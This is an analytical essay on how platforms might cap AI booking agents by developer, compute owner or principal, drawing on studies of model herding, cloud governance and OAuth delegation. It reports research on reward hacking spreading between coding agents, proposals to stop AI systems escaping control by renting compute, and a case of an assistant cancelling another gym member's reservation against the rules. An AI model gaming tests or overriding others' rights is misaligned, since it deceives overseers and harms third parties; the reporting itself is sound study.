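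Agents on a single model are worth even less as separate judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents, mainly running the small model Llama 3.1 8B, bet on 50 questions. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for the effective number of forecasters is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*),

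where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' errors. A result of 1.4 for ten agents implies a *ρ* of about 0.68. At that level, even a million agents would be worth less than 1.5 independent forecasters.

A platform could also ignore company names and measure how similar the models are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models. They measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. They then gave the models ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

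### Agents of one model in a shared market

The experiment closest to the booking site is a simulated freight market. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose among 20 carriers with limited capacity every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first of the three with room. When all the agents used the same OpenAI model, the most popular carrier got between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the run, even though the agents had not seen one another's choices.

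However, agents on Anthropic's and Google's models had the same favourite when they faced the same carriers. Counting by developer would have divided the demand into three groups that all wanted the same carrier. Over the month, demand spread out as busy carriers turned loads away and raised their prices. By the last five days, the top three carriers received 46% of recent first choices when all agents used OpenAI's model and 41% when they used a mix of all three developers' models. Five runs of the mixed market were too few to tell whether that difference was real. Showing agents how much capacity each carrier had left lowered the share much more, to 29%.

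Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) provide better evidence for counting by developer in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*. They simulated stock markets with 15 agents, using small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. After the same news about a company's financing, agents in all-Mistral markets placed only buy orders, while agents in all-Qwen markets placed only sell orders. In markets with five agents from each family, all the orders went in one direction in just 4 of 30 runs. A limit on one family's orders could therefore have reduced one-sided trading. But leading models may differ less than these small ones, since Kim and Ross both found that better models behave more alike.

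The number of agents using each model was also a poor guide to how many orders those agents placed. In another test, Li and Bandyopadhyay added explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs. The Mistral agents' share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although a third of the agents used Mistral both with and without the text. A limit meant to prevent herding should therefore count agents' actions.

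Some herding comes from agents reading the same text. In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which all the AI traders used one model. Prices followed the asset's true value more closely than in markets of random traders. But when every agent read the same commentary falsely calling the asset overvalued, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in the random-trader markets. Using several models would probably not have prevented this, because every agent would still have read the same commentary.

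Models from one developer can also behave very differently. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had groups of 720 agents recommend songs one after another, with each group using a single model. When agents saw earlier agents' recommendations, the groups moved away from their independent choices, on average about nine times as far as people did in an earlier experiment. When the songs were also sorted by popularity, they moved about four times as far as people did. The comparison is rough because people heard the songs and agents only read the lyrics. With sorted songs, OpenAI's GPT-5 stayed close to the human level, but its smaller GPT-5 nano herded much more. A limit for all of OpenAI's models would treat the two the same.

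Operators could try telling their agents to choose differently from other agents. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ezaki and colleagues tested this by asking language models and people to give an answer that differed from someone else's. They report that the models' answers remained about as similar as before, while people gave more varied answers. Having the operator's own software choose at random, for example among several suitable restaurants, is more reliable.

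However, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that seven agents running a mix of very small, old models overloaded a scarce resource more often than identical agents would. But Johnson calculated the result for identical agents by treating their decisions as independent coin flips, so the comparison excludes the herding that a developer-level limit is meant to prevent.

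### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also become alike by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to write code just to satisfy the test. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

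All the agents in these networks used the same OpenAI model, so the networks cannot show whether cheating spreads between models. In a separate test, Vaid showed other models a record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Several other OpenAI models cheated more often after seeing it, as did Llama and Qwen. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating could pass between different developers' models. Among three Claude models, they found that the rate of copying ranged from about 4% to 85%.

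These results are evidence against grouping agents by developer to contain cheating. Cheating can spread beyond one developer's models, and within Vaid's networks the model does not explain why only some agents cheated. The difference was whether they had seen a neighbour cheat. The task also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the network experiment. An operator can usually control which agents see one another's work, so it is better placed than the developer to stop the spread.

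### R, S and Ana under a developer cap

If the booking site applied its ordinary cap to each developer, R and all of S's customers would share ten tables. If they were counted separately, R's owner could hold 10 tables and the customers 3,000, so false aggregation is 3,010 − 10 = 3,000. R's agents might also book all ten tables before S's customers could book any. Ana would share an allowance with everyone else who had downloaded the same model.

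The total would also be far too low. If agents on the site used models from eight developers, they could hold only 80 tables between them, however many people wanted one.

The cap would still be easy to evade. Becoming a new developer would be expensive, but R could simply run agents on all eight developers' models. If its agents were fast enough, R could take all 80 tables, worth $400, and leave none for anyone else. Every other user would then have a reason to look for an obscure model whose allowance had not been used up.

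Counting by developer, like counting by operator, places an agent that serves several people in a single group, but only if the agent runs on one developer's models.

### A ceiling on one kind of action

A developer-level limit is more useful as a safeguard against many agents doing the same thing at once. Suppose a false report of food poisoning leads 60 agents on one developer's models to cancel bookings at the same restaurant within minutes. The booking site could accept the first 20 cancellations in an hour and ask the other 40 users to confirm theirs. Users with a good reason to cancel could still do so, and the restaurant would not lose most of its evening's bookings to a false report.

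The site could instead limit total cancellations at the restaurant, whatever model the agents used. This is simpler, and it would also work if several developers' models reacted to the report. But it could miss a fault that causes only a few cancellations at each restaurant. If an update made one model misread dates, its agents might cancel five bookings at each of 400 restaurants. No single restaurant would have reason to worry, but a site that counted by model would see 2,000 cancellations. It could then pause cancellations from that model's agents and warn the developer, the only party able to correct the model.

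People have little reason to evade such a ceiling, since few would gain much by cancelling without a confirmation. Wrongly counting strangers together also does little harm, because they share a short delay instead of ten tables. The site still has to decide how high to set the ceiling. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* suggests a method, which is to feed recorded decisions of AI agents into a simulated market and find how many agents it takes to cause a crash. A booking site could run a similar simulation with its own records. For popular restaurants, it should probably start by showing how many tables are left, since the equivalent worked in the freight market.

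### When the developer cannot control the agents

To enforce even a modest ceiling, the site must identify which model an agent uses. A Web Bot Auth signature points to the operator's keys, not the model, so the site would have to rely on the operator to report the model.

Once Ana has downloaded a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) to her computer, the publisher cannot see what her agent does, switch it off or make her install an update. The site can still limit agents that report using the model, but telling the publisher about a fault will not fix Ana's copy.

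Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). If the site attributes each fine-tuned version to the original publisher, it groups together companies that may have changed the model in very different ways. If it treats whoever did the fine-tuning as the developer, R could make 200 slightly different versions and claim 200 developers.

The relationship between two models may not be public either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, and a site that counted by company name would have treated them as separate.

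Many agents also use several models. For example, one may plan the task, another carry it out and a third check the result. If the models come from different developers, the site could count each action in full against every developer, much as the futures rule counts a jointly owned company in full against both owners. This prevents an operator from naming whichever developer has room left under its ceiling, but it uses up the ceilings faster. Counting the action only against the developer of the model that made the final decision would be less strict, but the site cannot see which model that was.

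Developers may not know their customers either, because many people buy access through intermediaries. Tieman and Markou reached 29 of their 38 models through one such service, OpenRouter. If R and S did the same, the developer might see only the intermediary's account. The developer could slow all the traffic from that account but could not block only R without the intermediary's help.

### Developers and their affiliates

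If a site does set a ceiling per developer, it should count all companies in the same corporate group as one developer. Otherwise a developer could release each model through a separate subsidiary and get a new ceiling for each one.

California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (2025), already groups developers this way. The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It imposes additional requirements on large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer with $300 million in revenue would therefore count as large if it had an affiliate with another $300 million.

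*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and that all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Grouping affiliates broadly does limited harm under such laws, because it mainly gives the companies more obligations. But if a cap on restaurant bookings grouped affiliates the same way, the companies' customers would be left without tables.

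## Counting by compute owner

An agent needs a computer to run on, even when its developer can no longer reach it, and the owner of that computer can switch the machine off. The owner can do this without understanding the agent or getting the operator's consent. If the operator has vanished and the agent is still running, this may be the only way left to stop it.

Servers are also harder to multiply than identities, which a script can create by the thousand. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that computing hardware suits regulators because they can detect it and measure its use, and because its owner can deny people access. The largest clusters are also few. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with enough power for a large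 AI training run, most of which do not hold AI chips. Governments already use banks to catch money laundering, and far fewer companies can host the most advanced AI than offer bank accounts.

Both papers also consider AI systems that escape human control. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could disable a system that spreads like a computer worm. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to make sure that each customer is a real legal entity, so that an AI system cannot rent machines for itself.

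### Owner, seller and tenant

"The cloud" can refer to the company that owns the machines or the company that sells access to them. With AWS, these are mostly the same company. But Microsoft has rented chips from a smaller cloud company, CoreWeave. If a business uses those chips through Microsoft, CoreWeave is the owner, Microsoft is the seller and the business is the tenant. A tenant can also sublet the machines to someone else.

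Confusing the owner of compute with its renter can leave a large gap in a rule. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Export controls based only on where the chips went would not have covered the companies that used them.

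Counting by compute owner is also complicated for a booking site because an agent often runs on two companies' machines. The harness may run on a server that S rents, while the language model runs in the developer's data centre. The site sees only the machine that contacts it, usually the one running the harness. Counting by compute owner gives a clear answer for an agent that serves six friends only after the site decides which machine's owner to count.

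If the site counted by tenant instead, it would mostly be counting operators. R's five companies would be five tenants and could hold 50 tables. The cloud company could help connect them, since it knows who pays each bill, but it would be less able to help count agents. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can measure how much computing a customer uses and probably tell whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Finding out more would require access to the customer's code and data. AWS could therefore tell the site that S is a large customer, but not how many of S's programs are trying to book a table.

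### Whom the rules for cloud companies count

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that US cloud companies verify any customer who uses about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They estimated that this training cost $50 million. The cloud company would convert each customer's hours of chip use into a total number of operations and monitor the customer more closely as that total neared the threshold. It would also identify the customer's beneficial owners and anyone the customer sublet machines to.

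Heim and colleagues developed the idea in 2024. In their plan, cloud companies would also keep records, check whether customers followed AI regulations and cut off those who did not. The plan covers technology companies that use their own data centres, so they cannot avoid it by calling the use internal. It targets workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more and leaves out ordinary customers.

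In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader check that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, however little they rented, and report those who trained highly capable models. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and the rule appears never to have taken effect. A booking site therefore can't rely on a US cloud company having checked its tenants in this way.

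Renting chips to foreign customers remained largely outside US export controls. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that position. The department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

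Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that suppliers and data centres must look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

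The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

It is less clear whose use the data centre must add up. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests they all count together. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to power provided to "an entity", which suggests each counts separately. If five unrelated Chinese companies each rented 3 million TPP from one data centre, their total of 15 million would exceed the threshold on the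 first reading, but none would exceed it on the second. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to ask what to add together.

The rule is more explicit about when to count data centres together. They count as one if they are linked so that they share resources and balance work as a single system. A customer who rented 10 million TPP from each of three unconnected data centres would apparently stay below the threshold at all three.

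| Measure | Whom it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | Tenants of US cloud companies | Computing used to train GPT-4 |
| Heim and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | Companies that build or run the most advanced AI, on rented or their own machines | Very large workloads |
| Proposed US identity rule, 2024 | Foreign tenants of US cloud companies | None for identity checks; training a highly capable model for reports |
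| US chip-access rule, 2026 | Data-centre customers from China and other listed countries | 12 million TPP |

Some checks do not depend on size. Under a US rule of January 2026, companies in China and Macau that import advanced chips must screen their customers, including those who use the chips remotely, to find any who are banned (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026)). This screening does not limit how much compute the other customers may use.

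### How many agents one server can run

A business can run very many booking agents without coming near these thresholds, because the harness needs little computing power. AWS limits each agent session on its AgentCore service to two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A large general-purpose server with 192 virtual processors and 768 gigabytes of memory could run 96 sessions at that limit, so three servers would be enough for R's 200 agents. In practice one might be enough, since agents spend much of their time waiting for websites and the model.

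The model needs far more computing power, but many agents can share it. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that each eight-chip server running its models could process about 73,700 input tokens per second or generate about 14,800 output tokens per second. At 20 tokens per second for each agent, close to the speed DeepSeek gave its users, one server could generate output for 740 agents at once.

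Suppose one booking takes 100,000 tokens of reading, mostly web pages, and 5,000 tokens of writing. For R's 2,000 tables, one server would then spend about 45 minutes reading and 11 minutes writing. These estimates are rough, because DeepSeek reached its speeds by spreading the work over many servers, a larger model would be slower, and newer chips are faster. But even if the job took ten times as long, R would need one server for less than half a day. At $5 per chip-hour, ten hours would cost $400, compared with $10,000 for the tables.

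Such a business would fall far below Egan and Heim's threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take an eight-chip H100 server about 80 years at full speed. The chip-access threshold is lower, but a tenant could use 95 servers without reaching it. At 740 agents per server, that is about 70,000 agents. The rule would not apply to R anyway unless R or its parent company were based in one of the listed countries.

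These thresholds were designed for other purposes. Egan and Heim explicitly left out the computing needed to run finished models at scale. They expected most customers to fall either far below their threshold or clearly above it, so that a cloud company would rarely have to judge a borderline case. R is in the first group, which the scheme was meant to leave alone. A much lower threshold would not solve the problem, because computing power is a poor measure of what an agent does. For example, a hospital that analyses scans may use a hundred times as much computing power as R without booking any tables.

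### Ten tables for a whole cloud

If the booking site gave each compute owner ten tables, R and S's 3,000 customers would have to share ten tables, because they use the same cloud company. False aggregation is 3,000, the same as when they share a developer.

Ana, who owns her machine, does better and keeps both her tables. But it would be odd for a site to give one person with her own computer the same allowance as all AWS users combined. People who wanted a table would have a reason to run their own agents at home, though many lack the skill or equipment.

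S's customers could not fix the problem by choosing more carefully, because they picked an assistant app and probably do not know which cloud it runs on. S could move to another cloud company, but it would then share that company's ten tables with a different group of unrelated users.

### Evidence from shared internet addresses

Websites have long used internet addresses as a stand-in for people, which causes problems when strangers share infrastructure. The older type of address, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so many internet providers have too few for all their subscribers and put hundreds or thousands of them behind one. Most of these people do not know that they share an address. Douceur's warning about relying on the bodies that allocate addresses applies here, because an address that once belonged to one household may now cover a whole district, and a limit per address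 no longer approximates a limit per household.

Cloudflare's researchers Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, measured the consequences in 2025. They first needed examples of shared addresses, since nothing in a web request indicates whether an address is shared. They had three main sources:

- More than 9,000 measuring devices around the world traced the path of their own traffic. An extra translation step inside the provider's network suggested that subscribers were sharing an address.
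- Some providers put abbreviations for address sharing in the public names of their machines.
- Public directories listed the addresses of VPNs and proxies, services that people choose to use to route their traffic through someone else's address. The researchers also subscribed to several VPNs.

This gave them more than 200,000 addresses that providers shared among subscribers, about 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 that served a single subscriber. They trained a classifier to tell the groups apart by their traffic, and it was right for 98% of the addresses in the test set. The variety of traffic was more informative than the amount, because a thousand households use many kinds of device and visit unrelated sites, while a single automated program may send just as many requests, but they all look alike.

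Websites that use Cloudflare slowed or blocked traffic from the addresses shared by subscribers three times as often as traffic from the others. Bot traffic does not explain the difference. Bots sent 4.8% of the requests from the median shared address and 4.7% from the median unshared one. The average was lower for shared addresses (7% versus 13.1%) because some unshared addresses carried only bot traffic.

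A simpler explanation is that many people sharing an address reach a fixed limit sooner. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, reports that a shared address sent about 16 times as many requests as an unshared one. The factor of three also counts addresses, and slowing a shared address may affect hundreds of people, so the difference in the number of people affected could be much larger.

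Poorer regions probably bear most of the harm. North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, before much of the world was online. The proportion of addresses that are shared is now highest in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and African providers also put more subscribers behind each shared address. Brazil, India and the United States have the most shared addresses in total. Giotsas and Fayed did not publish throttling rates by region, so the regional effect is an inference from where the shared addresses are.

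The comparison with cloud companies is imperfect, because a site has better grounds to suspect data-centre traffic, which mostly comes from software, than home traffic, which mostly comes from people. But in both cases, a fixed limit on something that strangers share falls hardest on those who share it with the most people, and the group that shares a cloud with S's customers is far larger than a thousand households.

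Cloudflare's remedy is to recognise shared addresses and treat them more carefully. A booking site could similarly give large clouds a higher cap, but it would have to know how many people each cloud serves, and R could use up the extra allowance.

### What it costs to spread out

Egan and Heim expected some customers to divide a large project among several accounts, cloud companies or shell companies. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, people similarly split them into smaller ones. Training a large model is hard to hide this way because it works best on thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and scattering the work over many data centres slows it down.

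Booking agents do not have this problem because they hardly need to communicate, so R's 200 agents work as well on 200 clouds as on one. Few companies can host the most advanced AI, but hundreds rent out small servers, often for about $5 a month. If the harness runs on such a server and calls a model elsewhere, each additional compute owner costs R about $5 a month plus the time to open an account, and brings in ten more tables, worth $50 in total. With 199 more owners, R would spend about $995 a month and gain tables worth $9,950.

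Home machines cost more at first, and R would have to sell 20 tables to recover the price of a small $100 computer. Electricity adds only a dollar or two a month, since a 10-watt machine uses about 7 kilowatt-hours. All the computers that R's owner buys should count as one owner's, but the site has no way to identify the buyer. R could also pay other people to run its agents at home. These people would have less to do than those who rented out Idena accounts, and even if R paid each home $14, it would keep $36 of every $50.

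If the site responds by counting everyone behind one internet address as one owner, it repeats the error that Cloudflare measured. Suppose Ana's provider puts 500 homes behind her address, and 30 of them want one table each. They could hold 30 tables if the site counted them separately, but only 10 if it counts them as one owner. False aggregation is therefore 20, and Ana may not get a table.

Cloud resellers create a different gap by renting machines in their own name and letting R use them for a small markup. This helps R if the site counts by tenant, because the cloud company's records show only the reseller, but not if it counts by hardware owner, because the machines still belong to the same company. For this reason, Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to ask large customers about subletting, but asking every customer with a $5 server would cost more than the server earns.

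Cloud companies could also compare customer lists to find someone who rents from several of them. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest, but they warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. The method also works only if a customer has the same name or number at each cloud company, so it would miss R if each of R's five companies used a different cloud.

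## Agents that act for several principals

When an agent books one dinner for six friends, a site that limits bookings per operator can count the booking against the agent's operator, but a site that limits them per user has to decide whose allowance it counts against. People who want more tables than the cap allows will try to influence that decision.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes US law on people who act for others. It has rules for three situations involving shared agents that also arise with AI agents.

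Several people can appoint one agent for the same task, which makes them coprincipals. For example, six colleagues might ask an assistant to find a restaurant for a team dinner.

A broker may act for people on opposite sides of a deal. Suppose one of S's customers wants to give up a table, another wants one, and S's agent arranges the transfer. The law normally forbids an agent to act for both sides of a deal unless both principals consent. The agent must also tell each of them that it acts for the other, along with any other facts that would reasonably affect their decision. A cap is simpler to apply than these duties because only one customer holds the table at any time. The table counts against the first customer until the transfer and against the second afterwards.

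An agent can also appoint a subagent, if authorized. S's assistant might hire a specialist booking agent from another company, T. The subagent then works for both S and the customer, and S is responsible to the customer for what the subagent does. The customer remains a principal however long the chain becomes, so if the site counts by user, hiring subagents creates no new allowance. If the site counts by operator, S could use T's ten tables after its own ran out.

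These rules only partly fit software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that legal agency rests on mutual consent, which software cannot give, and that the threat of a lawsuit does not deter a program. The agent may also be less loyal to its user than it appears. OpenAI's rules for its models, as of February 2025, ranked instructions from the companies that deploy a model above those from users. In one example from the rules, a model declined to discuss a competitor's product. Desai and Riedl conclude that an agent that behaved this way would legally be the company's agent, not the user's.

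They also explain that when a seller does not know whom an agent represents, the agent becomes a party to the contract, so that the seller has someone to rely on. A booking site could adapt this by counting each table against the operator until the operator names the users. Honest operators would have a reason to name them, although R could still give false names.

### Who controls a shared agent

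Economists call this situation common agency. Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) studies an agent whose decision affects several principals with conflicting wishes. Sometimes the principals choose to share the agent, as when several manufacturers sell through one broker. In other cases the agent already has the power to decide and others try to influence it. A state and a federal government, for example, may both use taxes to change how a firm behaves.

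In their model, each principal separately offers the agent a payment that depends on the outcome, and the agent responds only to the total offered for each outcome. Suppose five colleagues each offer $1 for a table at 7 p.m., and a sixth offers $6 for one at 9 p.m. The agent books 9 p.m. because it earns $6 instead of $5, even though five of its six principals wanted 7 p.m. Any of the five could reverse this by offering more than $2. A list of an agent's principals is therefore little help in working out who controls it.

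The model provides no natural way to divide the results either. Bernheim and Whinston found that the principals' shares of the gains are almost completely indeterminate, though each must get at least as much as it would without the agent. A site that splits a booking equally is using a convention, not measuring anyone's influence or benefit.

Bernheim and Whinston treat principals who decide together as a single principal, like shareholders who disagree but have a procedure for setting managers' pay. But giving every such group its own cap would be a mistake, because six people can form 57 different groups of two or more, and with a cap of ten tables each, those groups could hold 570 tables.

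### Four ways to count a shared booking

Suppose an agent holds four tables at different restaurants while the six colleagues choose between them. Ben started the task, and Ruth has the final say over what the agent books and cancels. The site could count all four tables against every principal, divide them equally among the principals, or count them all against whoever started the task (Ben) or whoever controls the agent (Ruth).

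| Counting rule | Ben | Ruth | Each of the other four | Total recorded | Most the six can hold for one dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full to everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4 | 60 |
| Whoever started the task | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 60, if they take turns |
| Whoever controls the agent | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10, if Ruth always decides |

The site compares each person's figure with the cap and never needs to add the figures up, so the total of 24 does not mean that it has miscounted its tables. The futures rule likewise counts a jointly owned company in full against each owner. But this method uses up allowances quickly when people share tasks. Someone who took part in three such searches at once would need an allowance of 12, even if each search ended in a single dinner.

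Equal shares are less restrictive, since they leave each colleague room for 9⅓ more tables. They work well if all six really are principals, because the group can then hold exactly as much as its members could separately.

Counting by initiator gives a definite answer, but the colleagues can have whoever still has allowance left start each task. Counting by controller prevents this as long as Ruth decides every time. If the six vote instead, no single person is in control. The futures rule would then treat them as one person because they act on an agreement, and together they could hold ten tables for the dinner.

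### Padding a booking with strangers

Equal shares fail when the other principals are principals in name only. A hoarder with a cap of 10 can name 39 strangers as coprincipals and book 400 tables. Each of the 40 people is then responsible for 400 / 40 = 10 tables, so nobody exceeds the cap. In general, if each person may hold *c* tables, naming *n* − 1 strangers raises the hoarder's limit from *c* to *n* × *c*. R could get all 2,000 tables by naming 199 strangers, which costs much less than forming companies or renting credentials.

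If the strangers have to agree, R has to pay them. Padding then costs about as much as renting credentials, but is still profitable.

With full counting, R gains nothing by adding strangers' names to a booking that also carries its own, because all 400 tables still count against R. But R can leave its name off and book ten tables under each stranger's name. The site then needs evidence that R is giving the orders, just as the CFTC needed evidence about who was behind the Hunt children's trades.

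### Using up someone else's allowance

Full counting has a different weakness, because it lets other people use up someone's cap. If R books ten tables and names Ana as a coprincipal, Ana can no longer book her two. R could name all 3,000 of S's customers on the same booking and block them all with a single allowance. R might well profit from this, because people who cannot book a table may buy one from R. With equal shares, each customer would lose only about 1/300 of a table.

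The site should therefore count a booking only against people who have agreed to it, and count it in full against each of them. The law on consent to conflicts of interest is a useful model. It requires the agent to disclose the relevant facts, and the consent to cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction the principal could reasonably expect. On the booking site, a request for consent would state how many tables the agent wants to hold and for how long. A clause in S's terms of service that lets S add customers to any booking should not be enough.

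The site also has to check consent itself, because it cannot rely on an agent to respect other customers' rights. FusionAuth, which sells login software, recounts an Australian news report from August 2026 about a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked his AI assistant to move him to the top. The gym's rules barred members from changing one another's reservations, but its booking system did not enforce this for cancellations. The assistant cancelled the first person's place on the list and could not undo it.

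Consent creates another loophole. If five colleagues decline and only Ben agrees, all 4 tables count against him, just as they would if tables were counted by initiator. This does little harm if the group wants one dinner, but it matters more with a reseller who has many willing helpers, because they can take turns being the one who agrees.

### Advisers who trade for many clients

Futures regulators count a client's account in full against both the client and the adviser who trades it. This prevents an adviser from building a huge position with other people's money, and a client from spreading money across several advisers to get around the limit. The CFTC exempts some clients from having these accounts counted against them, such as firms that hand their trading to independent managers, but those managers still have their own limits.

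The control test could be too strict if applied literally to AI agents. A customer may ask S for "somewhere nice on Friday" and let the agent choose the restaurant. If that means S controls the booking, as an adviser controls a trade, all 3,000 customers have to share ten tables.

Agency law allows this kind of discretion more readily. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by morning and picks a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. The assistant chose the courier but was still acting for the employer, and probably within the authority the employer had given.

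Under a cap on tables, each table should count against whoever decides who gets it. If S can book only for the customer who asked, the table should count against that customer, even if S's software picked the restaurant. If S books tables in advance and later assigns them to the customers who pay most, S controls a stock of tables much as R does, so those tables should count against S.

### What a delegation token shows

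To apply any of these rules, the site has to know whom an agent acts for. One source is OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. The app receives a token, a piece of data that it sends to the site with each request.

Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describes an extension called RFC 8693 that can put both a user and an agent into one token. On the booking site, it could work as follows:

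1. S's agent holds one token that identifies the customer and another that identifies the agent.
2. The agent sends both to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and asks for a token that works on the booking site.
3. The server checks both tokens and whether the agent may act for this customer. The customer's token can include a statement of who may do so.
4. The server issues a new token with the customer as its "subject" and the agent as its "actor".
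5. The booking site reads both names and can count the table against either.

If the agent sends only the customer's token, the new token contains no reference to the agent. Jones calls this impersonation because the site cannot tell the agent from the customer. The site can still count by user, but not by operator.

The statement in step 3 is a form of consent to being represented by the agent, but it does not show that the customer agreed to be one of forty people behind a booking for 400 tables.

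All of Jones's examples have a single subject, so they do not fit the six colleagues well. Their agent could collect a token from each of them, and the site could attach all six to the booking. But it is easier for the agent to use only the token of whoever logged in, usually Ben. A site that counts by the token's subject may therefore be counting by initiator without having chosen to.

Members of the OAuth working group at the IETF, the internet standards body, know that the format is limited. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the group in June that agents need a more capable delegation mechanism than a subject and an actor. Fletcher had asked Claude to find proposals about agents and delegation. It found 32 from the previous six months, seven of which dealt with the mechanics of delegation.

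### Chains of hired agents

When S's agent hires T's agent, T's agent becomes the actor in the next token, and S's agent moves into a record of earlier actors. Jones lets sites use that record for information but not to decide access. A site that follows the standard can count the booking against the customer or T, but it cannot refuse the booking because S has reached its cap.

This rule does not match agency law, which makes S responsible for the subagent it hired. It also leads to false aggregation if T is a popular specialist, because the customers of every assistant company that hires T would share T's ten tables. R could exploit it by hiring agents from 200 operators, each appearing as the current actor for ten tables. Counting by user avoids both problems as long as the tokens identify the real user.

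That is harder to ensure when the agents belong to different companies. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that the companies generally have no prior agreement covering the request, so the company receiving it has to judge an authorization issued by the other's systems. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and checking the whole chain of actors. It proposes six ways to record the chain, some of which reveal only part of it. A site that received a partial record could miss an operator it wanted to count.

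### Software, running copy or subagent

Even a complete chain is of limited use if it is unclear what each identifier refers to. At the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November 2026, the OAuth group discussed this with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software. Flanagan reports that people have not always distinguished between a piece of software and one running copy of it (an instance). Agents that create subagents also raise the question of what a site needs to know about each one.

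*Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* illustrates the distinction with a desktop application. The application is the software, and the copy on one person's laptop is an instance. A subagent that another agent starts for part of a task is also an instance and has its own cryptographic keys.

The choice of identifier makes a large difference to a cap of ten:

- If the identifier refers to S's software, all 3,000 customers share ten tables.
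- If it refers to a running copy, each customer with a separate copy can hold ten, but R's 200 agents can hold 2,000.
- If every subagent has a separate allowance, R needs only one agent that creates 199 others.

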